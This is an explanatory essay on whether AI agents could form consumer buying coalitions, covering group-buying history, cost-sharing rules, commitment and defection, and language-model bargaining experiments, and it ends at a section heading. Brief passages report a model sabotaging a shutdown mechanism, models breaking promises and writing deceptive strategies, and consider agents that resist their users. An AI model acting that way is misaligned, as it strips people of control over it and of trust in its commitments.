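This kind of payment addresses a problem that group-buying sites faced. *Incentive Mechanisms, Fairness and Participation in Group-Buying Auctions* describes sales in which the price falls as orders come in. While the price is still high, shoppers wait for one another to order, so the price stays high. Agents might make this worse because they can wait indefinitely. If ten thousand agents were all instructed to join only once the price had fallen, none would order and the offer would expire.

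### Why Mercata failed and Pinduoduo grew

Several companies tried to turn group buying into a business in the late 1990s. On two American sites, Mercata and MobShop, a shopper might agree to buy a video game for $50, and if ten more people signed up in time, all of them would pay $40, according to Slate.

The sites had less bargaining power than this suggests. They bought their stock before any group had formed, so they never went to a manufacturer with a group's promise to buy. Ordinary chains such as Best Buy ordered far more and presumably got larger discounts. According to Slate, a brief survey by *Money* magazine found that the group-buying sites were sometimes cheaper than ordinary online shops, but that savings were likely only on small items such as DVDs.

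Slate suggested that manufacturers might be using the sites to charge bargain hunters less without cutting prices for everyone else. Most people would rather pay full price than sign up for a group and wait several days, so the discount went mainly to people who would not otherwise have bought. If this is right, agents would undermine the discount by signing up and waiting on behalf of ordinary customers too. Sellers would then have little reason to offer it, because everyone could claim it.

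Mercata advertised heavily on television and lost $36 million in 1999 on sales of just over $6 million, according to E-Commerce Times' *Allen-Backed Mercata Bows Out*. It announced its closure in January 2001, a day after withdrawing a planned $100 million share offering. Its European counterpart, LetsBuyIt, listed its shares in Frankfurt in July 2000 and ran short of money within months. Both companies suffered because investors had turned against online shops of every kind, but Mercata's losses were so large relative to its sales that it would have struggled in a good year too.

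Pinduoduo, a Chinese shopping app that launched in 2015, made group buying work on a very large scale. It showed one price for buying alone and a lower one for buying as a team, often of only two people. A shopper could send a link to friends on the messaging app WeChat or join a stranger who was already waiting, and usually had a day to complete the team. In March 2021 the company reported 788 million active buyers for 2020, slightly more than its older rival Alibaba.

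Pinduoduo's teams filled quickly because they were small, and customers recruited one another, which spared the company some of the advertising that had cost Mercata so much. It also left merchants to supply the goods instead of buying stock. But its customers didn't negotiate. They saw both the individual and team prices before they formed a team, and two friends buying tissues have hardly more power over a seller than one. The team price was closer to a reward for bringing in a customer. Pinduoduo's growth is good evidence that people will join a group when joining takes seconds and the group rarely fails. A coalition that wants to threaten a broadband company needs thousands of members, so those who join early face the wait that Pinduoduo's small teams avoided.

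### Dividing the gains

Suppose a seller charges £100 for an item, or £90 each if a group buys three or more. Ann values the item at £95, Bob at £92 and Cal at £88. Game theorists describe this situation with a *characteristic function*, *v*, which gives the total gain *v*(*S*) that each group *S* could make by acting together. None of the three would pay £100, the price each would face alone or in a pair, so *v* is zero for every individual and every pair. Together they value their items at £275 and would pay £270, so *v* is £5 for the trio.

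The *core* is the set of divisions that no individual or smaller group could improve on by leaving. Here it contains every way of splitting the £5 in which nobody loses, because no one can gain anything outside the trio. Even giving the whole £5 to Ann would be in the core. The core rules out divisions that would break a group up, but it may leave many others to choose from.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, picks a single division. It imagines the members arriving one at a time and credits each with whatever the group gains at that moment, then averages this over every possible order of arrival. For member *i* of a group *N* with *n* members, the formula is

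φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every group *S* that does not include *i*. In the trio, whoever arrives last adds the whole £5. Each person is last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets about £1.67. Ann therefore pays about £93.30, Bob £90.30 and Cal £86.30.

This rule gives agents a reason to misreport. If Ann's agent reports £93 instead of £95, the trio's apparent gain falls to £3 and each member's share to £1. Ann then pays £92, which leaves her £3 better off instead of £1.67. But if all three agents understate their values by £2, the total comes to £269, which is £1 less than the bill, and the deal fails. Agents loyal to their own principals could easily lose a deal that would have benefited everyone.

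Charging everyone the same price reduces the temptation to misreport, because a buyer's report no longer changes what that buyer pays unless it changes who is in the group. In the example, though, Cal would drop out at an equal price of £90, and without him Ann and Bob don't qualify for the discount. Li, Chawla and colleagues (2003), in *Mechanisms for Coalition Formation and Cost Sharing in an Electronic Marketplace*, compared several rules and found that the more stable ones also tended to encourage honest reporting better. But no rule can collect exactly what the seller charges, never leave a member worse off, make honesty each member's best policy and also guarantee a reasonable amount of trade.

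Suppose a fourth buyer, Dee, values the item at £91. If all four buy, they gain £6 in total. If Ann, Bob and Dee buy without Cal, they gain £8, because Cal's item costs £2 more than it is worth to him and the group no longer needs him to reach three buyers. They therefore drop Cal, who can offer the least. A single price of £90 now works. It leaves Ann £5 better off, Bob £2 and Dee £1, and no smaller group could do better by leaving.

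Cal still influences the bargain from outside. Ann and Bob could take him back and gain £5 without Dee, so Dee can't hold out for more than £3 of the £8. If the four agree that only three of them will buy, the Shapley value gives Cal about 83p, because he adds to the gain in some of the orders in which the four could join. Ann, Bob and Dee could keep that money by leaving him out, so the Shapley division lies outside the core. A coalition that wanted to compensate people like Cal would need a rule that stopped the others from leaving to form their own group.

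### Finding the best groups

With one item and one discount, a program can find the best group by ranking buyers by what they would pay and adding them from the top. Grouping real shoppers is harder because one might accept a washing machine from either of two makers, another might want a matching washer and dryer or nothing, and sellers might offer discounts at different quantities. The program may then have to compare different ways of dividing the buyers into groups, a problem called *coalition structure generation*.

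*From Necklaces to Coalitions* (2026) lists the five arrangements that three agents can form: all together, all separate, or any of the three pairs with one agent left over. Ten agents can form 115,975 arrangements, and twenty can form about 52 trillion. Some methods avoid checking every arrangement, but finding the best one is NP-hard in general, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. It is even harder when one group's gain depends on what other groups do, for example when another coalition has bought the last of a supplier's stock.

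A coalition can usually settle for a good arrangement instead of the best one. *Algorithms for combinatorial coalition formation and payoff division in an electronic marketplace* (Li and Sycara, 2001) studies buyers who want several items together. Its method runs reasonably fast on large groups, and in simulations it captured a satisfactory share of the greatest possible gain. When prices followed a simple linear formula, it also divided the gain in a way that was in the core, meaning no subgroup could do better by leaving. So computation probably won't be what prevents coalitions from forming, provided the agents report their figures honestly.

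### Agreeing on words

A coalition might want things that are hard to express as a price, such as limits on what a company does with its members' data or a fair way to cancel a contract. To demand these as a group, the members have to agree on a text.

*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) simulates a way for agents to reach a compromise. Each agent starts with its own ideal sentence about how to deal with global warming. A mediator picks two groups, asks a language model for ten sentences that combine their positions, and proposes the one closest in meaning to the average of the two positions, weighted toward the larger group. In the simplest version, agents accept the proposal if it is closer to their ideal than the status quo is. The process repeats until one group contains a majority of the agents.

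The best version of the mediator needed 4.8 rounds on average, compared with 7.5 when the language model wrote only one candidate sentence and 41.8 when it wrote random ones. Most of the reduction came from using a sensible draft instead of random sentences. Some runs never finished because agents followed the acceptance rule strictly and could move only if enough of their group agreed.

This set-up leaves out much of what makes real negotiations difficult. The mediator knows every agent's ideal sentence, and no agent lies about it. How much an agent would dislike a sentence is estimated by computing its distance from the agent's ideal, but "the company may share your data" and "the company may not share your data" can score as similar on such measures. The process also stops once a majority agrees, which could leave almost half the members with a text they reject.

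Better evidence comes from real people. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with the Habermas Machine, an AI system that collected the private opinions of people who disagreed and drafted statements for the group. Participants preferred its statements to those of a human mediator, and the groups moved closer to agreement. However, they only had to agree on opinions and had no money to divide.

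### Letting language models form the groups

Researchers have also begun to let language models decide which group to join. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had six agents answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Two agents ran on each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. In each round, the agents saw the current groups and considered whether to move, but only one could. Each of the study's 2,400 runs ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds.

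With a simple prompt, the agents reached a stable arrangement in 41.8% of runs. This rose to 58.4% when the prompt told them to reason step by step, and to 73.2% when it took them through each group's skills, overlaps and coordination costs. A simple rule of always joining the group with the best immediate payoff produced a stable arrangement in 52.1% of runs, more than the simple prompt did. In one unstable run, an agent repeatedly joined and left the same group.

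These percentages are weak evidence of whether the groups were worth joining. Guo and colleagues valued a group by the best score among its members in each skill, minus a penalty that rose with the group's size. By their figures, every agent is worth at least 0.51 alone, while no pair is worth more than about 0.20 per member. By that measure, every agent should have stayed alone. But they tested stability by asking the models whether they wanted to move, so the test mainly measured how consistently the models answered. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. Guo and colleagues suggest that groups of more than about 15 agents may first have to form smaller groups, and a coalition of ten thousand households would be far larger.

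Membership in this experiment depended on skill. In a buying coalition, the harder test is whether agents with conflicting interests can agree on a plan. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) tested this with three agents, all running on Qwen3-Next-80B. Each had instructions to get the best result for a different group. One agent publicly requested a plan, another chose which of four plans to put to a vote, and all three had to approve it. If any agent rejected it, each group received a known fallback payoff.

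In one game, the three agents' fallbacks were 41, 42 and 42 points. The second agent requested a plan that would have given them 51, 58 and 60. The first agent, which controlled the ballot, proposed one that would have given them 77, 33 and 71. The second agent voted no, and all three were left with their fallbacks. A record of the vote would make the second agent look like the obstacle, although it had asked for a plan that would have benefited all three.

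In all 60 games, the agent that stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan requested one that would help everyone, yet only six games ended in such a deal. When the proposer could also see how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. That small change made a large difference, but the proposer still did only about as well as if it had chosen at random, because two of the four plans in every game helped everyone. The voters did much better. Across both versions, they passed all 37 offers that helped everyone and blocked all 83 that would have hurt one group.

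A coalition could avoid vetoes by letting a majority decide, but the majority could then harm other members. Ali had earlier run 12 games with GPT-4.1 in which interests conflicted, each in two versions. Majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, and all 15 made one group worse off. Under unanimity, only two offers passed, and both helped everyone. Giving every member a veto may work with three agents but would not with ten thousand, so a large coalition would need another way to protect members whom the majority could exploit. Changing who controls the ballot might help. If the proposer had put the other agent's request to the vote in the 60 Qwen games, every ballot would have contained a plan that benefited all three groups, though Ali did not test that rule.

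## Could a coalition make its threats believable and stop members defecting?

A coalition that has agreed on its demands still has to convince the company that it will leave if refused. The ten thousand broadband households would struggle to do this, because each gains £15 a month from its present line and would gain only £10 from the slower rival. If the company refuses a discount and they all leave, each household is £5 a month worse off, so nobody has a reason to carry out the threat once it has failed. The company can foresee this, so it refuses.

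*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents in wages. Such a threat works only if the union first changes its own incentives so that it would strike, and lets the employer see this. Schelling noted that pooled strike funds have this effect, because each union then has less to lose from a strike. A boycott fund could do the same for the households. If it paid £6 a month to each household that moved to the rival, leaving would be worth £1 more than staying. Someone would have to provide the £60,000 a month this would cost, while the company would lose £150,000.

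Members can also free-ride on the boycott itself. Even if a month without broadband would win everyone a lower price, each household would rather stay connected while the others went without.

### A negotiator who cannot give way

Schelling's central idea was that people can gain in bargaining by giving up their freedom to compromise. He imagined a buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he shows the bet to the seller. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so the seller can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

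An agent with fixed instructions can achieve the same thing. In another of Schelling's examples, a board of directors authorises its negotiator to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. The seller has to know about the limit and believe nobody can change it. If the limit is secret, the seller may hold out for more, and both sides may lose the deal. An agent may also have its own reasons to stand firm. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more believably than a motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims. A provider that negotiated for many coalitions would have a similar reason to carry out its threats.

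Hadfield and Koh apply this idea to AI agents, whose preferences, unlike those of human negotiators, people could in principle choose quite freely. They suggest studying this as a "preference selection game", in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. For example, a household might give its agent a strong aversion to paying more than £35 a month for broadband. The company would still earn £10 a month at that price, so it would do better to accept if it could verify that the agent would never pay more.

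*Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019) points out that designers also have to decide where one agent ends and another begins. A coalition could therefore replace ten thousand negotiators with a single agent that acts for all its members. The company could not then win over individual agents, though it could still make offers to the people behind them.

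Some evidence suggests that people behave more steadily when they delegate decisions. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a research review, describes experiments in which people behaved more fairly in bargaining games when they acted through a programmed agent. The review attributes this partly to their being unable to respond to other players by changing course mid-game. A household with a phone, however, can change course at any time. The review also mentions studies in which delegation made people more selfish or more willing to cheat.

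### Buying off forty-one members

Suppose a coalition has 100 members and will win £10 for each of them if at least 60 hold out. Giving in would cost the company £1,000. Instead, it can privately offer 41 members slightly more than £10 each to drop out. Each of the 41 does better by accepting, whatever the others do. That leaves 59 members, so the coalition collapses. The company has spent about £410, and the loyal members get nothing. Economists call this a *divide-and-conquer* offer.

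It costs even less if members expect the coalition to fail. They then expect to gain nothing by holding out, so a payment of 10p is worth taking. Forty-one such payments come to £4.10, and the coalition fails as members expected.

The theory comes from research on exclusive contracts, in which a dominant company signs up so many customers that a rival cannot survive on those who remain. In *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991) accept that this is normally too expensive, because customers want compensation for losing the chance of a better deal. They argue that it can be profitable under limited conditions, including that a rival needs a minimum size to operate. A coalition that needs 60 members to hold out is vulnerable for the same reason. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston extended the analysis to sellers that pay some customers well and the rest nothing.

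If the company had to make everyone the same offer, it could not win over just 41 members. An offer of just over £10 would attract all 100 and cost more than giving in. The company could still offer everyone 10p and hope that members accepted because they expected the others to, but members who could talk beforehand might agree to refuse. In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) tested this in a laboratory, with volunteers as sellers and buyers. When sellers had to treat buyers alike, communication between the buyers made exclusion less likely and led sellers to make more generous offers. When sellers could treat buyers differently, they responded to communication with divide-and-conquer offers. Agents let members communicate with very little effort, but a company that can make private offers could reduce that advantage.

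### How large a deposit would need to be

A coalition could require a deposit from each member and keep the deposit of anyone who defects. With a £15 deposit, a member who expects the coalition to succeed would lose £25 by dropping out (the deposit plus the £10 gain). Buying off 41 members would now cost the company at least £1,025, so it would do better to concede.

A £15 deposit is too small if members expect the coalition to fail, because the deposit is then all they have to lose, and the company can break the coalition for about £615. A £25 deposit would make defection too expensive for the company to buy, whether members expect success or failure. Defectors would also have to lose their deposits even if the coalition collapsed, because otherwise members who expected a collapse could leave without losing anything.

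The required deposit also depends on how many members must hold out. The table shows the smallest deposit, in whole pounds, that would make breaking the 100-member coalition more expensive than conceding.

| Members who must hold out | Members the company must buy off | Cost with no deposit | Deposit needed if members expect success | Deposit needed if they expect failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 71 | £710 | £5 | £15 |
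| 60 | 41 | £410 | £15 | £25 |
| 90 | 11 | £110 | £81 | £91 |

The coalition cannot choose the top row at will, because the number of members it needs depends on how many lost customers the company can tolerate. A company can cheaply break a coalition that needs nearly all of its members. In the middle row, the safe deposit is two and a half times what each member hopes to win. At that ratio, a broadband saving of £60 a year would require a £150 deposit, which would exclude some of the households that most need the discount.

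The coalition also needs a way to hold members' deposits. Agents could use a *smart contract*, a program that holds funds and pays them out under fixed rules, usually on a blockchain. Members would not have to trust an organiser to return their deposits, but the program would need evidence of who had defected. If a household renewed with the company by phone, the program would have no record of it. The company would, but it has a strong reason to keep quiet, and it could disguise a payment for defecting as a loyalty discount. Agents could share their principals' bank records, although a household could pay from an account hidden from its agent.

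A deposit that stops individual members from leaving may still not make the group's threat believable. In Schelling's house example, the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Similarly, if forfeited deposits go to the remaining members, those members can vote to return all the deposits once a boycott has dragged on and everyone wants to reconnect. A company that expects such a vote will wait for it.

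The coalition could prevent this by naming an outside recipient, such as a charity, and giving nobody the power to release the deposits early. Schelling also imagined institutions that people could trust to hold such commitments because their business depended on never renegotiating. But a commitment that nobody can cancel is dangerous when circumstances change. If the rival network broke down in the second week, the households would have to stay offline or lose their deposits.

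### What AI agents do with their promises

Experiments suggest that enforcement matters a lot when AI agents make the promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) assigned language models public announcements of what they would do in six simple games. Each model saw all the announcements and then chose privately, with no penalty for breaking its own. Recent models readily broke their announcements when they gained by it. However, the researchers wrote the announcements, so the results may not show how models treat promises they make themselves.

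Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested whether AI models keep their promises to each other. Two copies of the same model played a board game in which they paid for each move with a chip of the right colour. Each began with many chips of one colour and none of another that it might need. They could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep these promises. Across six models, players failed to deliver 32% of the promised payments, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

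In other versions, the players first negotiated a contract. One kind listed squares, and a program transferred the chips when a player reached them. In the other kind, a language model reread the players' conversation at each turn and decided whether their agreement covered the move. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the coded contract and 46% with the conversational one. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, but players with a conversational contract made fewer of the extra trades they still needed, often on the grounds that they already had an agreement.

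On boards where only one player could finish alone, coded contracts also raised the weaker player's score by 68% and left the stronger player's about the same. That gain may have come more from the stronger player's poor bargaining than from any protection the contract gave. When contracts transferred points instead of chips, stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it demands came out 7.4 points ahead on average, in a game where finishing was worth 20 points.

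*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation. It tested six AI models in four games where each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. On a scale from 0% (everyone acts selfishly) to 100% (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 7% without any of these supports. The average rose to 59% when they played repeatedly with the same partners. It reached at most 32% when partners changed but each player could see the others' past conduct, so agents' reputations may be a weak basis for a coalition.

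Two other arrangements worked better. The average reached 80% with contracts that moved payments between players, and 70% when players could hand their decision to a *mediator*, a program with published rules that acts for everyone who delegates to it. A mediator might cooperate only if every player has delegated. Similarly, a coalition's coordinator could call a boycott only after enough agents had signed over their purchasing decisions.

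Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the most successful models. Cooperation then rose to about 100% under contracts, mediators and repeated play. But the experiment guaranteed that contracts would be honoured, and no game had more than three players. Even under these conditions, it remained stable for everyone to act selfishly and reject every contract, because no player could do better by changing course alone. Coalition members who expect one another to defect would likewise have no reason to cooperate alone.

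### Promises that depend on other promises

*Conditional commitments* extend the idea of an assurance contract to how members behave after they join a coalition. An agent might promise to stay away from the company for as long as 60 others do the same.

Conditional commitments can be impossible to satisfy together when each depends on the other. If Ann's agent will copy whatever Bob's does, and Bob's will do the opposite of Ann's, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) presents commitments that avoid this problem and proves that they let two players reach any feasible outcome that leaves each at least as well off as they could guarantee alone. The commitments are voluntary, so either player can still play the original game without one.

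The theorem shows what is possible, and it does not favour the weaker side. If there is no rival network, it allows a broadband price of £26, just above the company's cost, or £54, just below what the line is worth to the household. It also requires that the players can see and rely on each other's commitments.

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the result to players with private information. The players can agree that each will reveal what it knows only if the others do too, and anyone who breaks the agreement is punished and learns nothing. This might let agents in a coalition share the highest prices their principals would pay without revealing them to a member that shares nothing in return.

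The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a particularly strong form of conditional commitment in 2004. In a *program equilibrium*, each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it acts, and neither could gain by submitting a different program. Suppose Ann and Bob each get £2 if both hold out and £1 if both buy. If only one buys, the buyer gets £3 and the other gets nothing. Ordinarily, each does better by buying, whatever the other does, so both buy and get £1.

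Now suppose each submits a program that holds out if the other program is identical to itself and buys otherwise. Both programs hold out, and Ann and Bob get £2 each. If Bob switches to any other program, Ann's program buys and he gets at most £1. The same is true for Ann, so neither has a reason to switch. But a single different character would make the programs buy, so agents from different providers would never cooperate.

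*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a more flexible program called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each needs a proof about a program that is itself looking for a proof. DupocBot also cannot be exploited, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will.

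Real agents would rarely see each other's full code, so Duclaux and colleagues also modelled programs with only partial information about their opponents. In their experiments with a game like Ann and Bob's, cooperation increased as the programs learned more about each other.

Personal agents are hard to inspect in this way because they run on language models with billions of parameters, and researchers cannot yet prove how such a model will behave in a negotiation. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that others may not be able to inspect all of a program and that its owner may change it afterwards. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models to interpret other agents' programs. This is more practical than a proof, but the interpretation could be wrong. That risk is real because Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source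 Games*, found that language models writing programs for such games produced deceptive strategies as well as cooperative ones.

A coalition could avoid some of these difficulties by keeping the commitment outside the language model. For example, a short program could control a household's payments and block any payment to the broadband company before 1 March. The program would be easy to read, but members would still need evidence that it was the one running and that the household had no other way to pay.

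### Principals who overrule their agents

A household may be harder to bind to a threat than its agent is. *Social Choice for Moral AI* (Conitzer, 2023) illustrates this with a cartoon in which one self-driving car asks another whether its occupant would take back control and pull over if followed too closely. The other car answers evasively, and the first takes this as a yes and tells it to move aside. A nervous passenger can give way however firmly the car is programmed. Similarly, a broadband company could bypass an agent that won't yield and email the household a private discount.

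Some people may not give their agents enough control. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiations between several parties, suggests that losing control may put people off delegating to an AI agent even when it would earn them more. But the study did not directly measure discomfort with losing control. A simpler explanation is that participants may have doubted the agent's ability, since they had not been told how well it performed.

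A boycott would be more believable if each member's agent refused to let its user interfere. Hadfield and Koh ask whether AI agents will accept changes to their preferences, and cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for switching it off. Few people would want software that controls their bank account to resist them in this way, even if it helped them in a dispute with their broadband provider.

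A deposit is a safer compromise, because members can still overrule the agent but lose money if they do. A household that suddenly needs a connection for work can reconnect and lose its £25. This works only if the penalty is lawful and large enough to deter people who have merely received a better offer. A coalition could also excuse genuine emergencies, but it would need a way to check them, and the company could help members invent them.

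### When both sides refuse to move

Companies can make commitments too, and often make them first, since a posted price is usually in place before any coalition forms. Schelling observed that if both sides can make absolutely binding offers, the first to do so wins, because the other can only accept or walk away. He also noted that negotiators justify refusing a concession to one person by saying they would have to give it to everyone.

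A company can make that defence true by promising every customer, in its contracts, the lowest price it gives anyone. Suppose the broadband company has made this promise to its 50,000 customers. A £5 discount for the 10,000 households in the coalition would then have to go to everyone, which would cost the company £250,000 a month. Losing those households would cost only £150,000, so it would let them leave. The promise appears to protect customers, but it would make the company less willing to bargain with any group of them.

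If both sides commit at the same time, they may reach no deal. Schelling compared this to two people who bargain by post and each sign a final offer before the other's letter arrives. Suppose the coalition and the company each choose either a flexible agent or a rigid one, without seeing the other's choice. A deal creates £30 a month for each household connected, and two flexible agents split this equally. A rigid agent insists on £20, and a flexible one accepts the other £10. The table gives the household's gain first and the company's second.

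| | Company sends a flexible agent | Company sends a rigid agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Coalition sends a flexible agent** | £15, £15 | £10, £20 |
| **Coalition sends a rigid agent** | £20, £10 | £0, £0 |

Each side wants a rigid agent if the other's is flexible, and a flexible one if the other's is rigid. If neither can tell what the other will do, the only balanced outcome is for each to choose a rigid agent a third of the time. Talks then fail one time in nine, and each side gains £13.33 on average, less than the £15 it would get if nobody could commit. Hadfield and Koh warn of a "race to the bottom" in which the freedom to choose agents' preferences destroys gains in this way.

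Deadlock is less likely if bargainers can back down but lose something by doing so. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models this situation. In the model, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately, while others may take longer. A coalition that renewed the same contract every year might therefore have less trouble than one making its first demand.

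Schelling thought that commitments were more convincing when they rested on a principle than when they rested on an arbitrary figure. A demand that existing customers pay no more than new ones, for example, is easier to defend than a demand for a price of £34.60. A coalition would need to word that demand carefully, though, because the company could also comply by charging new customers more. Schelling also thought that a negotiator could make it easier for an opponent to back down by reinterpreting the opponent's earlier position.

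## How well do AI agents bargain for people now?

Researchers have mostly tested AI agents that each bargain for one person. Today's agents can close sensible deals with little supervision. But some get much better terms than others, the people who lose out may not notice, and many agents reveal information that a careful human negotiator would keep secret. Putting agents into groups creates further problems.

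### Two office markets

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let its AI model, Claude, buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. Each person got $100 to spend and took less than ten minutes to tell Claude what they might buy or sell and at what prices. Their agents then advertised and haggled on the messaging service Slack without consulting anyone. The agents listed over 500 items and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already owned. The employees then met to swap the goods.

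Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which nobody carried out the deals. In the real market and one of the copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then among the most capable models available. In the other two copies, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead, so the comparison between strong and weak agents comes from simulated sales of real belongings.

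People did better with Opus than with Haiku. They completed about two more deals each, and for the same item Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Those differences are sizeable, since the average price was about $20. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several bidders pushed the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for it and came down to $35.

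The participants hardly seemed to notice the difference, rating the deals as equally fair whichever model had made them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, though 28 people are too few to rule out that some could tell. Baronchelli (2026) suggests in *Who governs the swarm?* that this was because people could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got.

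A coalition could make such gaps easier to see. If members' agents reported the prices they got, a household paying £40 for broadband would learn that its neighbours were paying £35 for the same service.

Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no clear benefit. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher, and the advantage was no longer statistically significant once Anthropic controlled for this. Aggressive buyers paid no less than others. But an experiment this small could easily miss a modest effect. The market was also unusually friendly, since the traders were colleagues with free money to spend, and no agent faced a company that would lose profit by conceding.

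Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled follow-up experiment. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for something they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs of books.

Of the 45 possible pairs among ten books, the agents got about 27 right, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing, though Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The agents traded well on what they knew, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. When Anthropic reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model again affected the outcome more than the instructions did.

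A five-minute chat might be enough for an agent to learn what someone wants from something as simple as broadband, but even a skilful negotiator can get a good price on something its user doesn't want.

### Bad deals and unequal ones

In 2025, the main concern was that agents would make obvious mistakes with other people's money. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu et al., 2025) simulated consumer markets in which AI agents acted for both buyers and sellers. Some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable deals, and results varied widely between models.

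Stronger models now rarely make the worst of these mistakes, at least in controlled tests. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand for the goods was. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. Mid-range models did so in 0.6%, and each company's best models never did. A short program that calculates the profit before anyone signs could catch these errors, even for a cheap agent.

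The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and together captured about 95% of the possible gain. They took almost three rounds of offers on average, whereas perfectly rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. If each round had reduced the value of the deal, as it does in the standard theory, the extra rounds would have wasted between 21% and 34% of the possible gain. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test, not a forecast. Agents can exchange offers in seconds, so the delay would matter mainly when a person had to approve each round.

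Models from different companies divided the gains very differently. The table shows the buyer's share when the same model played both sides. The last column applies these shares to the earlier broadband example, in which a line costs £25 to supply and is worth £55 to the household.

| Company | Buyer's average share of the gain | Range across its models | Broadband price at the average share |
|---|---|---|---|
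| OpenAI | 40% | 38–42% | £43 |
| Google | 50% | 44–54% | £40 |
| Alibaba | 70% | 53–91% | £34 |

The 70% figure comes from Alibaba's Qwen models bargaining with each other. A high share for the buyer therefore means a low share for the seller, so the figure doesn't show that Qwen models bargain well. When Qwen's best model sold to other companies' best models, it kept only 27% of the gain. Against its rivals, Google's best model got 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer.

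Within one company's range, the more capable model tends to get a larger share. When the weaker GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer, against a GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. This fits Project Deal, where all the models came from Anthropic. Between companies, capability was a poor predictor of who would gain. A household choosing an agent would need to know how well the agent buys, preferably from the model the household's broadband company uses. Few households could find that out, but a coalition could run a few hundred practice negotiations before choosing an agent and share the cost among its members.

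### Do instructions matter?

Both Anthropic experiments suggest that the choice of model matters more than the instructions, but two studies cited by Liang and Xu found a bigger role for instructions. In an international competition by Vaccaro and colleagues (2026), 286 people wrote instructions for agents that then held 182,812 negotiations with one another. The strategy in those instructions was a central influence on the results. A 2025 experiment by Imas and colleagues kept the model the same and varied the people who instructed it. The agents reproduced and amplified the differences between those people.

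These findings are compatible. Anthropic's volunteers made a few remarks about tone in a short interview, while the competitors wrote whole strategies to win. Telling an agent to be tough may achieve little because it doesn't specify what to offer or when to stop.

Liang and Xu's own experiment suggests that it is more useful to tell each agent how quickly a deal would lose value for both sides if they delayed. Among the factors the experiment varied, these figures accounted for 90% of the variation in how the agents split the gain. Theory predicts such an effect, because a bargainer who loses less by waiting has less reason to accept a poor offer.

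An agent can be more or less patient than the person it bargains for. A household that needs broadband by Monday could tell its agent to bargain as if it had until March, though the household would still suffer if the talks dragged on. Liang and Xu therefore separate how much waiting actually hurts the user from how patient the agent is instructed to be, and they treat the agent's patience as a free choice for whoever deploys it.

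In the experiment, each side knew the other's stated patience and had no reason to question it. A broadband company would want evidence that a customer could wait, such as an existing contract with months left to run. Coalitions face the same problem of being believed when they threaten to leave.

### Secrets, consent and a refusal to budge

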